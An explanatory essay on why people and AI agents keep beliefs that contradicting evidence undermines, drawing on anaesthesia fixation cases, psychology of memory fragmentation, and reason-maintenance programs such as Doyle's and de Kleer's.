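# When contradicting evidence is seen but the belief it undermines is kept

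## The steps between seeing evidence and changing a belief

Belief revision is how a person, an organisation or a machine changes its beliefs in response to new information. Logicians and philosophers study how it should work, while psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers study how it works in practice. Often, someone makes an observation, could report it if asked, and still keeps a belief that it undermines. Researchers who study accidents call this fixation. *Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994), a study of how incidents develop in operating rooms, defines it as a failure to revise an assessment or a plan despite opportunities to do so. *No simple fix for fixation errors* (Fioratou, Flin and Glavin, 2010) describes it in anaesthesia as concentrating on one aspect of a case at the expense of more relevant ones. Both definitions describe the outcome, so explaining a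 fixation requires splitting the path from observation to changed belief into steps and finding which of them failed.

### The bronchospasm case

A healthy middle-aged man came in for oral surgery, and the team passed a breathing tube through his nose into his windpipe. The person placing the tube watched it go in. The lungs were then hard to inflate. The team attributed this to bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways within the lungs, and did not consider other causes. The man died from lack of oxygen.

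Ortega and Nasrullah (2019) report this case in *On Reducing Fixation Errors*, published in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, a US non-profit. They name one possibility that the team overlooked, a kink in the tube inside the windpipe, but they do not say that anyone found a kink, so the true cause remains unknown. The criticism of the team doesn't depend on the true cause, because the team considered only one of several possibilities. When a patient with a breathing tube is hard to ventilate, the possible causes include a blocked or kinked tube, a patient biting on the tube, a faulty circuit or ventilator, severe bronchospasm, and air trapped under pressure around a lung (Bohringer and Vo, *Airway obstruction during anterior cervical spine surgery*).

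A case in Mumbai began almost identically but ended well. In *Accidental inferior turbinectomy*, Ubale, Chhatrapati and colleagues (2018) describe passing a tube through the nose of an 18-year-old with a broken jaw. The bag was hard to squeeze, the chest did not move, and the monitor detected no exhaled carbon dioxide. They checked the tube's position with a laryngoscope, found it correct, suspected bronchospasm and gave several drugs for it, but nothing changed. They then took the tube out and found it completely blocked by soft tissue, a piece of the inferior turbinate (a ridge inside the nose) that the tube had torn off on its way through. They ventilated the patient by mask, put a new tube through the other nostril, and the operation went ahead.

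Both teams made the same first guess, which was wrong in Mumbai. The Mumbai team had some luck, because the patient's oxygen saturation was 98% when the tube came out. Ortega and Nasrullah do not say how long the other team had.

### Premises, degrees of belief and likelihood ratios

A premise is a belief or assumption, stated or not, that other beliefs or a plan depend on. In Mumbai, the decision to treat the lungs depended on the premise that air could get through the tube. The laryngoscope had confirmed where the tube was but not that it was open, and the two are easy to confuse.

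An unstated assumption is a premise that nobody has put into words, often because nobody noticed relying on it. Cook and Woods give an example from heart surgery. A doctor started a pump to deliver a drug that lowers blood pressure, and the pump sounded an alarm because a valve further down the line was closed. The doctor opened the valve, and the drug began to run freely. The pump measured flow by counting drops, and a free stream forms no drops, so it sounded the same alarm again, apparently for lack of flow. By now the patient's blood pressure was falling, and the doctor pressed the button marked "off". This cut the pump's power, but the drug kept flowing. When the team searched for the cause of the low pressure, they saw that the pump was off and ruled it out. They assumed that no drug could be flowing if the pump was off, and because nobody had stated this assumption, nobody was in a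 position to question it.

A degree of belief is a number for how firmly an agent holds a belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An anaesthetist might give bronchospasm 0.8 and a kinked breathing tube 0.2. A signal is an observation that, correctly understood, counts against something the agent believes. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under its rival. A thin suction catheter is much more likely to stick partway down the tube with a kink than with bronchospasm, so seeing it stick strongly favours the kink. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds between two explanations are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the anaesthetist thought bronchospasm four times as likely as a kink, and then saw a result ten times more probable with a kink, they should now favour the kink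 by ten to four.

For both teams, the tight bag counted against the premise that the tube was open, because a blocked tube makes a tight bag far more probable than an open one does. But bronchospasm also makes a tight bag probable, so squeezing the bag again could do little to show which was the cause. That takes discriminating evidence, an observation more probable under one explanation than under another. Passing a catheter or a thin camera down the tube can supply it. *Cardiopulmonary Arrest Precipitated by Supraglottic Kinking of Polyvinyl Endotracheal Tube* (APSF, 2021) describes a confirmed case of kinking in which the doctors could not get a bronchoscope down the tube, saw the kink, and restored normal ventilation as soon as they replaced the tube.

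### Five steps, and how each looks when it fails

Registering an observation means taking it in, so that the agent could report it if asked. An agent that fails to register a signal can't report it, and its later behaviour makes sense given what it knew. In the pump case, an aluminium shield hid the shrinking bag of drug and the pump's sensor obscured the drip chamber, so the flow never registered, although the falling blood pressure did.

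Linking means recognising which premise the signal bears on. An agent that fails here can describe the signal accurately, and may even respond to it, without considering the premise it threatens. Cook and Woods describe an elderly patient with heart failure who needed a clot removed from an arm. The anaesthetist believed that the patient was carrying too much fluid, as people with heart failure often do. But the patient also had very high blood sugar, had received a diuretic and was passing a lot of urine, all of which pointed to too little fluid in the circulation. The anaesthetist treated the low oxygen and the high blood pressure separately and did not connect the high urine output to the patient's fluid level, though he could explain the connection afterwards. Cook and Woods call such knowledge inert, meaning that the person has it but does not recall it when it is needed. The bronchospasm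 team's failure looks similar, because they felt the resistance, attributed it to the lungs and never asked about the tube.

Revising means giving up a premise or lowering confidence in it. At this step, the agent may mention the signal and the premise together, and even admit that they conflict, yet remain exactly as confident as before. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) describes a lesson in which most pupils believed that a light bulb uses up some of the electric current. The teacher put a meter on each side of the bulb, and the two readings matched. Many pupils declared that the apparatus was broken. They understood that the readings contradicted their belief, so linking had succeeded, but they kept the belief.

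Propagation means updating the beliefs connected to one that has changed. Once the Mumbai team knew that tissue had blocked the tube, the silence through the stethoscope was no longer evidence about the lungs. Squeezing the bag harder now looked dangerous, since it could have driven the tissue deeper, and inserting the tube through the right nostril looked like a mistake. An agent that fails to propagate a change will say that a premise is false but keep asserting things that only that premise supported. Students do this when they accept a law of physics in class but keep their old theory for the world outside.

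Acting is the last step, and failure here is the easiest to see from outside, because the agent says the right thing but carries on with the old plan. However, a correct action doesn't reliably show that the earlier steps succeeded. The team in the pump case chose an ideal drug to raise the patient's blood pressure, and the patient came to no harm, but the team still didn't know that the pump was the cause.

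The steps need not happen in this order. The Mumbai team removed the tube before they knew anything was wrong with it. The drugs' failure gave them some reason to doubt the premise, and removing the tube would both test it and fix the problem if it was false. Even slight doubt can justify a major change in action when the test is easy and safe enough.

An observer cannot tell which step failed from behaviour alone. Cook and Woods relay three patterns seen in fixated teams. Some teams jump between hypotheses and never reach the correct one ("everything but that"). Some repeat one action or recheck one reading ("this and nothing else"), which is how Ortega and Nasrullah classify the bronchospasm team. Others carry on as though nothing were wrong ("everything is OK"). A team that rechecks one monitor ten times may never have thought of the alternative, or may have considered and dismissed it.

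### Four things that look like a failure to link

Never perceiving the signal is the simplest of these failures to rule out, if someone asks the person soon enough what they saw. Investigators already distinguish it from later failures. NORCAL's *Claims Rx*, an insurer's publication for doctors, describes a study of US malpractice claims that sorted lapses in anaesthetists' awareness into errors of perception, comprehension and projection (anticipating what comes next). Seeing the signal but failing to link it to the belief is an error of comprehension.

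Forgetting is harder to identify, because by the time anyone asks, a person who never linked the evidence to the belief may no longer remember it either. A reminder can help. Someone who forgot a reading will usually see its importance on hearing it again, whereas someone who never linked it to the belief will probably confirm the reading and carry on. The reminder must repeat only the observation, since explaining what it implies would supply the missing link.

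People who reject evidence because they want to keep a belief have linked the two, since they can hardly defend a belief against evidence they don't see as relevant. They often make this link quickly. Chinn and Brewer note that a belief can become entrenched because it serves strong personal or social goals. They cite a study of classes in which more than half the students were creationists. Before a three-week unit on evolution, 1% of students agreed that someone had put fossils on Earth to confuse humans; afterwards 7% did. Chinn and Brewer think some students added this idea to protect their belief in creation. The sign of this motivated disbelief is an explanation of why the evidence doesn't count, which a person who hasn't made the link doesn't need.

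Discounting a signal is sometimes correct. A pulse oximeter, the clip that measures oxygen through a fingertip, can be unreliable when blood flow is poor, so a reading of 80% may be an emergency or a measurement error. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who reckoned that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great discovery will be right 95% of the time. Giving up a belief that the evidence does not undermine is also an error, called over-revision. One way to tell a good reason from an excuse is to ask whether the person would have raised the same doubt about a welcome result. In experiments by Gorman, people heard that 20% of contradicting results might be wrong. This was a legitimate reason for some doubt, but they often used it to reject whatever contradicting results they got.

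In Chinn and Brewer's classification, people who meet data that contradict their theory ignore the data, reject them, declare them outside the theory's scope, put them aside for later, reinterpret them, change a peripheral part of the theory, or change the theory itself. When Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested this list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, they added an eighth response, professing uncertainty about whether the data are valid. They trace the original seven responses to three decisions: whether to believe the data, whether the data can be explained, and whether the theory has to change. All three decisions seem to assume that the person has already compared the data with the theory, so the classification does not cover cases where the person never connects the two.

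[Correction: the last sentence above has a garbled opening. It should read: "All three decisions assume that the person has already set the data beside the theory."]

If that never happens, the case counts as "ignoring", but so do cases of a different kind. One of Chinn and Brewer's examples is Maria, a pupil who read a passage tracing milk back to green plants and reported that it was about getting milk from cows. They could not tell whether she had skipped the new information or read it very superficially. They count both as ignoring, although the difference matters for finding a remedy.

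Hindsight makes all of these judgements harder. Cook and Woods warn that people who know the answer are tempted to decide that a cue "should" have alerted those involved. Even with the anaesthetist who misjudged the patient's fluid, Cook and Woods could not establish whether he had misunderstood the physiology, had been too busy to think it through, or had not recalled it.

### Language-model agents and their traces

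A language-model agent is a text-generating program run in a loop, where it chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results. To identify an unknown solution, it might pick a reagent, read what happened in a simulated test tube, and choose the next test. Its trace is the written record of its observations, reasoning and actions in one run. Researchers can use a trace to check whether a result ever reached the agent, which they can't establish for a surgeon through an interview. A trace is weaker evidence about linking, because a model may use a result without mentioning it.

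*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific domains. A language model labelled the steps in the traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, updates and so on, and marked which steps drew on which. In 68% of traces the agent gathered a result and went on without incorporating it, and only 26% contained a belief revised because evidence had refuted it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. The 68% may also include traces where the unused result contradicted nothing, so it doesn't measure how often agents failed to connect contradicting evidence to a belief. Neglect was most common, at 82%, in routine workflows, where many results may call for no change of mind.

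### Why the failed step matters

More data helps someone who never saw the contradicting evidence, but it does little for someone who saw it and didn't link it to the belief, because they will probably miss the link again. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) reports that once experienced analysts have the minimum information they need for an informed judgement, more information generally makes them more confident but not more accurate. This supports the claim only indirectly, because the finding is about information in general, not contradicting evidence.

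Ríos-García and colleagues came closer to testing this directly. They gave agents portions of earlier successful runs, including the tool calls, results and reasoning. On a machine-learning task, one or two successful steps were enough to improve performance. When the task was to identify molecules from spectra or ions from chemical tests, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Missing steps between seeing evidence and changing a belief would explain this result, but so would a lack of chemistry knowledge. Two of the three models effectively lacked the knowledge needed for the spectra task.

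Checking the airway pressure again would only have shown the bronchospasm team what they already knew, that the lungs were hard to inflate. They needed something to make them question the tube, such as passing a catheter down it or following the rule that Ubale and colleagues recommend, "when in doubt, take it out". Pupils who blame the meter might instead need a second meter that they have checked themselves. An agent that has dropped a premise but kept the conclusions it supported needs a list of those conclusions.

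## How beliefs are stored, and why an observation may not reach the one it contradicts

Whether someone links an observation to the belief it contradicts depends partly on how memory stores beliefs and finds them again.

Most writers on the subject start by rejecting the view that memory works like the system of beliefs described in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). In that paper, the American philosopher W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a field of force that touches experience only at its edges; he later used the image of a web. A conflict at the edge forces changes further in, and each change forces others, because the beliefs are logically connected. If memory worked this way, an observation would reach every belief it bears on, and people would almost never fail to link the two.

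Quine may have meant this as a standard for rational people, not as psychology. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, reads it as a description of how people think, partly because Quine elsewhere explained the links between sentences by conditioned response. Cherniak objects that this description leaves out how often people fail to make those links.

### Why nobody can check everything

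Quine's picture is partly right, because almost any belief can turn out to bear on almost any other. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) gives the example of a person whose beliefs about pop music and palaeontology seem unrelated until the person learns that they all came from the same liar. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this property isotropy.

Finding contradictions among stored beliefs is a search problem. Someone with 1,000 beliefs, surely far fewer than any adult has, would have 499,500 pairs to check (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2). At one pair per second, that would take nearly six days.

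Checking every pair of beliefs would also miss some contradictions. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that the railway in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. A thousand beliefs form 166,167,000 sets of three, which would take more than five years to check at the same speed. The number of sets of all sizes has 302 digits. Logical shortcuts can reduce the checking, but no known method is fast for every collection of beliefs.

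A single new observation is easier to check, since there are only 1,000 beliefs to compare it with. But many observations contradict a belief only when combined with a second belief. For example, heavy urine output counts against the idea that a patient is carrying too much fluid only for someone who also remembers what high blood sugar or a diuretic does. If the observation has to be compared with two beliefs at a time, there are again 499,500 pairs to check.

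AI researchers met a version of this difficulty as the frame problem. It was originally the question of how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. Philosophers widened it to ask how any reasoner finds the relevant facts without going through the irrelevant ones. Daniel Dennett's essay *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates the problem with imaginary robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this but had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would also bring the bomb. The designers then build a robot that works out all the consequences of its plan. Its bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot is designed to ignore irrelevant consequences,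 but its bomb goes off while it is still identifying thousands of them.

The first robot fails to link what it knows to its plan. The other two are so thorough that they never act.

### A small active memory and a large store

Cherniak's alternative, in *Minimal Rationality* (1981), is that having beliefs requires making some of the useful inferences from them, but not all. No creature could draw every conclusion from its beliefs, because even one with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the universe runs down, would have finite memory and time. But someone who lives below a dam, believes it will break if it rains, and sees that it is raining needs to conclude that the dam will break. A creature that never drew useful conclusions like this could not act on its beliefs, and Cherniak argues that it would not count as having any.

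Which inferences a person makes depends on memory. In the model that Cherniak takes from psychology, active memory holds about six items, each for less than half a minute unless the person repeats it. Everything else is in long-term memory, which has no practical size limit. A person can combine beliefs in an inference, or notice that they conflict, only when those beliefs are active at the same time, and a stored belief has almost no effect until the person recalls it.

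Cherniak's simplest example is Jones, who proves a = b at one stage of a long derivation and b = c at another. Jones would agree to either result if asked. Yet Jones may later wonder whether a = c and be unable to tell, because the two results are not active at the same time. It would be odd to say that Jones had stopped believing one of them.

The store is also organised, and people search only the part where they expect to find what they need. Smith, another of Cherniak's characters, wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty and holds a lit match near the opening to see inside. He knows that flames ignite petrol and that the match has a flame. But he is looking for light, so he thinks of the match as a light source and doesn't recall his belief about petrol, which is stored with ways of starting fires.

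The third example comes from the history of medicine. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures. They also knew that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. They did not consider that the mould might release something that acts against bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory contamination and the second under theory.

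This is a plausible guess, but nobody tested it on the microbiologists. Some may have had the idea and thought it not worth pursuing. The model fits the inert knowledge that Cook and Woods described in the anaesthetist who misjudged a patient's fluid. It also fits what the psychologist William McGuire called the Socratic effect, in which people's views become more consistent merely because someone asks them to state several related ones, which makes those views active together.

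### Different information for different purposes

Lewis explained his own mistake about Princeton by saying that his beliefs were in fragments, and that only one fragment guided him at a time. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* describes how such a person would behave. If someone asked Lewis which way was north, he would point along the tracks when he was on the train, but across the street when he was on Nassau Street. He has two mental maps of the town, each internally consistent, and uses them in different places.

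Egan argues that Lewis's behaviour would be badly explained if he instead had a single map containing a contradiction. At any given moment he acts like someone with a sensible map, never like someone who thinks Princeton has an impossible layout.

Where a person is does not fully determine which fragment of their beliefs they use. Egan adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a shrewd chess player plays an excellent game while giving other players terrible advice. Different beliefs must be guiding his moves and his advice at the same time.

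Egan's most useful example of missed evidence is a story that a friend reported as true. The friend was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the house lost power and the television went off. Unable to watch the film, the friend went upstairs to check email on a computer, which did not work either. The friend already knew that computers need electricity. In Egan's terms, the news of the power cut updated the friend's beliefs about the television but not the fragment containing the beliefs about the computer. Egan adds that if every fragment received every update, the fragments would become more and more alike, and it would be hard to see how they had ever become separate.

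Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, offer a precise way to describe such people. They use an access table, which lists the information a person can use immediately in each kind of situation, rather than what the person believes. The table below combines two of their examples. In one, Jack has a neighbour he rarely sees, and in the other, a witness to a crime has two incompatible memories of the culprit.

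| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Jack hears the name "Beatrice Ogden" and has to say where she lives | She lives in apartment 23-H |
| Jack hears "23-H" and has to name the person who lives there | None |
| The witness picks someone out of a line-up | The culprit had a thin, bearded face |
| The witness helps an artist draw the culprit | The culprit had a fat, beardless face |

Only a description that includes the situation can distinguish this witness from a second one who did the opposite, picking beardless men from line-ups and describing bearded ones to the artist. "Confused about the beard" would apply equally to both.

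Asking people after a missed signal whether they knew a fact therefore shows only that they can recall it when asked. If asked at any point, the friend in the power cut would have said that the computer needed electricity. A better test recreates the task that required the fact, without mentioning the fact.

### Are the fragments real?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum think memory consists of separate fragments that a person can access independently, whereas Elga and Rayo do not claim that rows in an access table correspond to parts of the mind. A fragment's heading is usually the place or situation where the person learned something, and the same belief may exist in several fragments. An inconsistency within a fragment prompts revision, but one between fragments can last until something activates both. The fragments then merge, and the weaker belief drops out or moves elsewhere.

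Some of the evidence comes from conditioning. If a dog learns in one room to expect food when a bell rings, and then unlearns this in a second room where the bell brings no food, the old response returns when the dog goes back to the first room. People show the same effect. This is easy to explain if training in the second room created a new record and left the old one unchanged.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite experiments by Vul and Pashler, who asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them again without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was greater after three weeks. If people had used everything they knew the first time, a second guess should only have added noise. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the two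 guesses drew on different stored information.

In the experiment closest to this subject (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. According to the fifth message, the room where the fire started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. One group read in the next message that the room had contained neither. Later, 90% of those who saw a correction still referred to the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire. When asked about the toxic fumes, for example, one answered "Burning paint." Yet more than 90% of the group that received the immediate correction could recall it. They presumably understood what it was correcting, but did not apply it when explaining the fumes.

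Separate fragments could account for this, but not easily. All the messages concerned the same fire and came one after another, so if new fragments open mainly in new surroundings, the messages would seem to belong in the same one. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the change in time may have been enough to separate them, or that people filed the paint under causes of the fire and the correction elsewhere. If time were the reason, one might expect a correction at the end of the messages to work less well than an immediate one, but the two groups performed alike. Participants may instead have kept using the paint because the correction left them with no other explanation for the fire. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that they have not proved fragmentation, and suspect that the truth lies somewhere between it and the web.

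In *Against fragmentation*, Norby doubts that fragments explain anything. The first objection is that fragments don't match the divisions psychologists have found in memory. Whether someone recalls a fact depends on how recently and how often they have used it, and on whether something around them cues it. A person who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing "Sal". Cues can also separate facts that the same memory system stores. A picture of an octopus may bring to mind what someone knows about octopuses but not their beliefs about spiders, even if the two conflict and both belong to the system for living things.

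Norby's next objection is that this explanation may be circular. Fragmentation theorists say that people act on a belief when its fragment is active. But if "active" just means that the beliefs in the fragment are guiding what the person does, their claim is only that people act on a belief when they are acting on it. For example, if the only evidence that Smith filed matches under light is that he held one near a petrol tank, the filing doesn't explain his mistake.

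The objection is much weaker when a theory specifies in advance what will activate a fragment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum try to do this. They predict, for example, that someone who learns a new word in a particular café will recall its meaning faster after a reminder of the café. An experiment could prove them wrong. Norby can reply that once psychologists know which conditions bring a belief to mind, those conditions provide the explanation and fragments are unnecessary. The reply seems right for single facts. Fragments would add to the explanation if facts learned together also tended to be recalled together, and if people noticed contradictions within such groups much more often than between them. The second prediction matters most for missed evidence, and the experiments above don't test it directly.

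Elga and Rayo make no claim about mechanism, and they recognise that a table with a separate row for every situation would merely list what the person does. They therefore require rows broad enough to reveal a pattern while still covering most of the behaviour. This requirement is not an exact rule, and Egan calls the question of how to avoid triviality open and urgent.

Norby also argues that the theory cannot distinguish belief from going along with something. If a friend says "the man with the gold tooth stole my hat", a listener who knows the tooth isn't gold may talk as though it were, without believing it. Elga and Rayo's partial answer is to attribute a belief only if the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour people normally associate with it. Talking as though the tooth were gold in one polite conversation isn't enough, but how much would be enough remains vague.

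Even if Norby is right about fragments, most of the explanation of missed evidence still holds. Because recall depends on cues, a person can observe something without recalling the belief it contradicts, whether or not beliefs are stored in separate fragments.

### Beliefs as answers to questions

In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek (2024) argues that fragmentation allows too much. If a person can believe something in one fragment and its opposite in another, we can infer almost nothing about what they don't believe from what they do. Hoek wants a theory on which people can miss hidden contradictions but avoid blatant ones.

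On this view, every belief answers a question, and a question is a way of dividing up the possibilities. "What month is it?" divides them into twelve. "What date is it?" divides each month into days, so the question about the month is part of the question about the date. Anyone who believes that it is 13 March therefore believes that it is March. Two questions overlap when some question is part of both, and a minimally rational person's beliefs must agree wherever their questions overlap. Such a person can't believe both that Jill and Jack are over 21 and that Jane and Jill are under 18, because the two beliefs give conflicting answers to the question of how old Jill is.

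Contradictions can survive where no such shared question exists. Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that it is on Wednesday. His diary shows nothing for Wednesday evening, so he also believes that he is free then. These beliefs answer three questions that don't overlap: whether he has to go, when the party is, and what he has to do on Wednesday. But if Joe combines the date of the party with each of the other two beliefs, both combinations answer the same new question, whether he has to go to Sarah's party on Wednesday. One answer is yes and the other is no, so he can't miss the conflict.

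On Hoek's account, linking an observation to a premise requires asking a question that both answer. The bronchospasm team had separate answers to where the tube was and why the lungs were hard to inflate. Asking whether air could get through the tube would have connected the two.

As a description of ordinary people, though, the account looks too strict. Hoek suggests that outright splits may occur in people with split brains or dissociative personalities, and regards such splits as pathological. But the participants in the warehouse study were not patients, and many of them seem to have given two answers to the question of whether there was paint in the room. They recalled being told that there was none and then explained the fumes by burning paint. Hoek claims only that ordinary people mostly meet the standard, so one experiment doesn't refute him, but it suggests that two beliefs can stay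 separate even when they answer the same question.

### States that feed few inferences

Some information in a person's head has so few connections that nothing said in conversation is likely to reach it. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes beliefs as inferentially integrated, meaning that almost any belief, combined with suitable others, can help support or undermine almost any other. He contrasts them with subdoxastic states, which are below the level of belief and help produce beliefs, but only through a few narrow connections.

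Suppose a linguist believes that no rule of grammar has a certain feature. If the linguist came to believe in a particular rule that has it, that new belief would contradict the generalisation. But the linguist's brain, like any fluent speaker's, may already use this rule to tell good sentences from bad ones. (Stich doubts that speakers store grammar in quite this form, but the example doesn't depend on it.) In that case, the linguist's brain already contains a counterexample, but it does little except help the linguist judge sentences, and it has no effect on the belief it refutes.

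The isolation works in the other direction too. To turn right, a cyclist usually begins by steering slightly left. Elga and Rayo note that most cyclists do this but can't explain it, and tend to describe the opposite. Hearing the correct account might change what they say, but probably not how they ride, and hearing a false one probably wouldn't make them fall off.

Unstated assumptions can therefore be of two kinds, which have to be uncovered in different ways. In the pump case, the doctors assumed that no drug could flow while the pump was off. If asked, they could probably have stated this and then doubted it, so it was an ordinary belief that nobody recalled. Asking won't reveal a cyclist's hidden knowledge of steering, so an observer has to infer it from how the cyclist rides.

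### What separation costs and saves

Two posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argue that people should connect their beliefs more. Will Newsome's *Taking Ideas Seriously* (2010) urges readers who change a belief to update everything that depends on it. Luke Muehlhauser's *Connecting Your Beliefs* (2011) adds that changing one belief cannot change another if the two are unconnected. Muehlhauser describes reading an argument by the statistician I. J. Good that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and realising that this conclusion followed from things he already believed.

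Newsome's advice in effect makes Quine's web of belief a goal, and nobody could follow it exactly. Muehlhauser's point is sounder. However intelligent a person is, and however willing to follow an idea wherever it leads, they may still miss a consequence because nothing brings the relevant belief to mind.

Dividing 1,000 beliefs into 20 compartments of 50 reduces the number of pairs to check from 499,500 to 24,500. The other 475,000 pairs go unchecked, and some contradictions will be among them. Cherniak argues that a mind like ours has to accept this. To act sensibly, it must recall useful beliefs in time, and because it cannot search everything, it must keep related beliefs together and search a few groups. In his words, "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." His argument shows that some division is necessary, but people may still divide their beliefs badly. If the compartments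 are too small, people will miss most useful inferences because the beliefs involved will be in different compartments. Even a sensible number of compartments won't help if they group the wrong beliefs together.

Keeping beliefs separate can also limit the harm done by mistaken ones. Egan argues that people who form some of their beliefs unreliably may do better to keep those beliefs apart from the rest. An anaesthetist who believes a false oxygen reading of 80% and follows through its implications may end up doubting the tube, the ventilator and the diagnosis, all of which were fine. But separation would also have kept a true reading from affecting those beliefs, so its value depends on how reliable the source is and how much harm a missed warning would do.

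Following every consequence is impossible, and following as many as possible can spread errors. It makes more sense to examine the few premises that a plan depends on, especially where a mistake would be hard to undo. Smith needed to think about petrol before he lit a match, but he could have left nearly everything else he knew about matches unexamined.

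## Recording what each conclusion rests on

A record of the reasons for each conclusion can partly make up for failures of recall. Anyone with such a record can look up which conclusions depended on a premise that turned out to be false, or which premises led to a false conclusion. In the 1970s, AI researchers began writing programs, called truth maintenance systems, to keep these records. The name is too strong, because the programs can determine only what follows from what, not whether any of it is true. Jon Doyle, who designed one of the best-known systems, later used the more modest name "reason maintenance".

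### How Doyle's program withdraws a conclusion

Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, briefly describes the program he published in 1979. The program works alongside a second one, the problem solver, which contains the knowledge of the subject, draws the inferences and reports each one. Doyle's program stores a node for every belief and a reason for every inference. Each reason lists the beliefs that must be present, the beliefs that must be absent, and the conclusion that follows.

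Each node is either "in", meaning the system currently believes it, or "out". A node that is out merely lacks support, so "the tube is open" and "the tube is blocked" can both be out. A node is in only if a chain of working reasons leads to it without going in a circle, so two beliefs supported only by each other are both out.

An assumption is a belief that the system holds as long as it does not hold some other belief. For example, the system can assume that a breathing tube is open as long as it has no reason to think the tube is blocked.

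Suppose an anaesthetist with a tight bag, like the one in Mumbai, makes three assumptions:

- A: the suction catheter is thin enough to fit down the tube.
- B: the tube is open.
- C: the hoses between the bag and the tube are clear.

A and B imply that the catheter will pass. The anaesthetist concludes from B, C and the tight bag that the lungs are causing the resistance. (This ignores some other causes, such as a tube in the wrong place.) The anaesthetist then tries the catheter, and it sticks.

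The problem solver marks "the catheter will pass" as contradicted by what happened. Doyle's program then traces the prediction back to the assumptions behind it, A and B. It leaves C unchanged because the prediction didn't depend on it. The records don't determine whether to give up A or B, but they show which other conclusions depend on each.

| Belief | Before the test | After giving up B | After giving up A |
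|---|---|---|---|
| A: the catheter is thin enough | in | in | out |
| B: the tube is open | in | out | in |
| C: the hoses are clear | in | in | in |
| The catheter will pass | in | out | out |
| The lungs are causing the resistance | in | out | in |

If the program gives up B, the assumption that the tube is open, it adds a reason to believe the tube is blocked, which is that the catheter is thin enough and still stuck. It then automatically withdraws the conclusion about the lungs, although nobody had tested that conclusion. If someone later measures the catheter and finds that it was too thick, the program withdraws A, and the reason to believe the tube is blocked no longer holds. The program then restores B and the conclusion about the lungs, without anyone having to work it out again.

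Tracing a contradiction to its sources in this way is called dependency-directed backtracking. Simpler programs undo their latest choice, whether or not it contributed to the contradiction. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, shows the difference with a deliberately awkward puzzle. It has three unknowns, each either 0 or 1, and checking a value means calculating the factorial of a number around 100,000. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 of these calculations, and undoing the latest choice each time takes 14. With proper records, the program needs only six, one for each value of each unknown.

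### Keeping rival possibilities open

Doyle's program holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. This is inconvenient for a doctor who wants to compare a blocked tube and bronchospasm as possible diagnoses. De Kleer designed a version that can hold both at once.

De Kleer's program gives every belief a label listing the smallest sets of assumptions from which the belief follows. In the catheter example, "the catheter will pass" has the label {A, B}, and "the lungs are causing the resistance" has {B, C}. When the catheter sticks, the program stores {A, B} as a contradictory set, which de Kleer calls a "nogood", and deletes it from every label. The prediction about the catheter now has an empty label, so it no longer follows from any consistent set of assumptions, but the conclusion about the lungs keeps its label.

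The program can report, without choosing between A and B, that someone who assumes B and C should still blame the lungs, while someone who assumes A and C has no grounds to. To tell whether a belief holds under a set of assumptions, it only has to check whether that set contains one of the sets in the belief's label.

Storing contradictions saves a lot of later work because, if assumptions A and B contradict each other, any larger set that includes both is contradictory too. A thousand assumptions form 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sets, and a single contradictory pair rules out a quarter of them. De Kleer considers the method practical even at that size, because in most problems the contradictions show up in small sets.

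An earlier program of de Kleer's, LOCAL, shows how explicit assumptions help in finding faults. It diagnosed electronic circuits by making a separate assumption that each component worked. From these assumptions and a few measurements, it predicted what should happen elsewhere in the circuit. When predictions conflicted, at least one of the components they relied on had to be faulty, and the best next measurement was the one that would reveal most about the components still in doubt. The anaesthetists who blamed the lungs had no list of the assumptions behind their conclusion, so nothing prompted them to ask about the tube.

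### What the records cost and what they miss

If every reason is an ordinary inference, the time Doyle's program needs for an update grows, at worst, with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Ten times as many beliefs could take a thousand times as long, though Doyle says updates are usually much faster. If reasons can also depend on something not being believed, as assumptions do, the worst-case time in a typical system grows exponentially.

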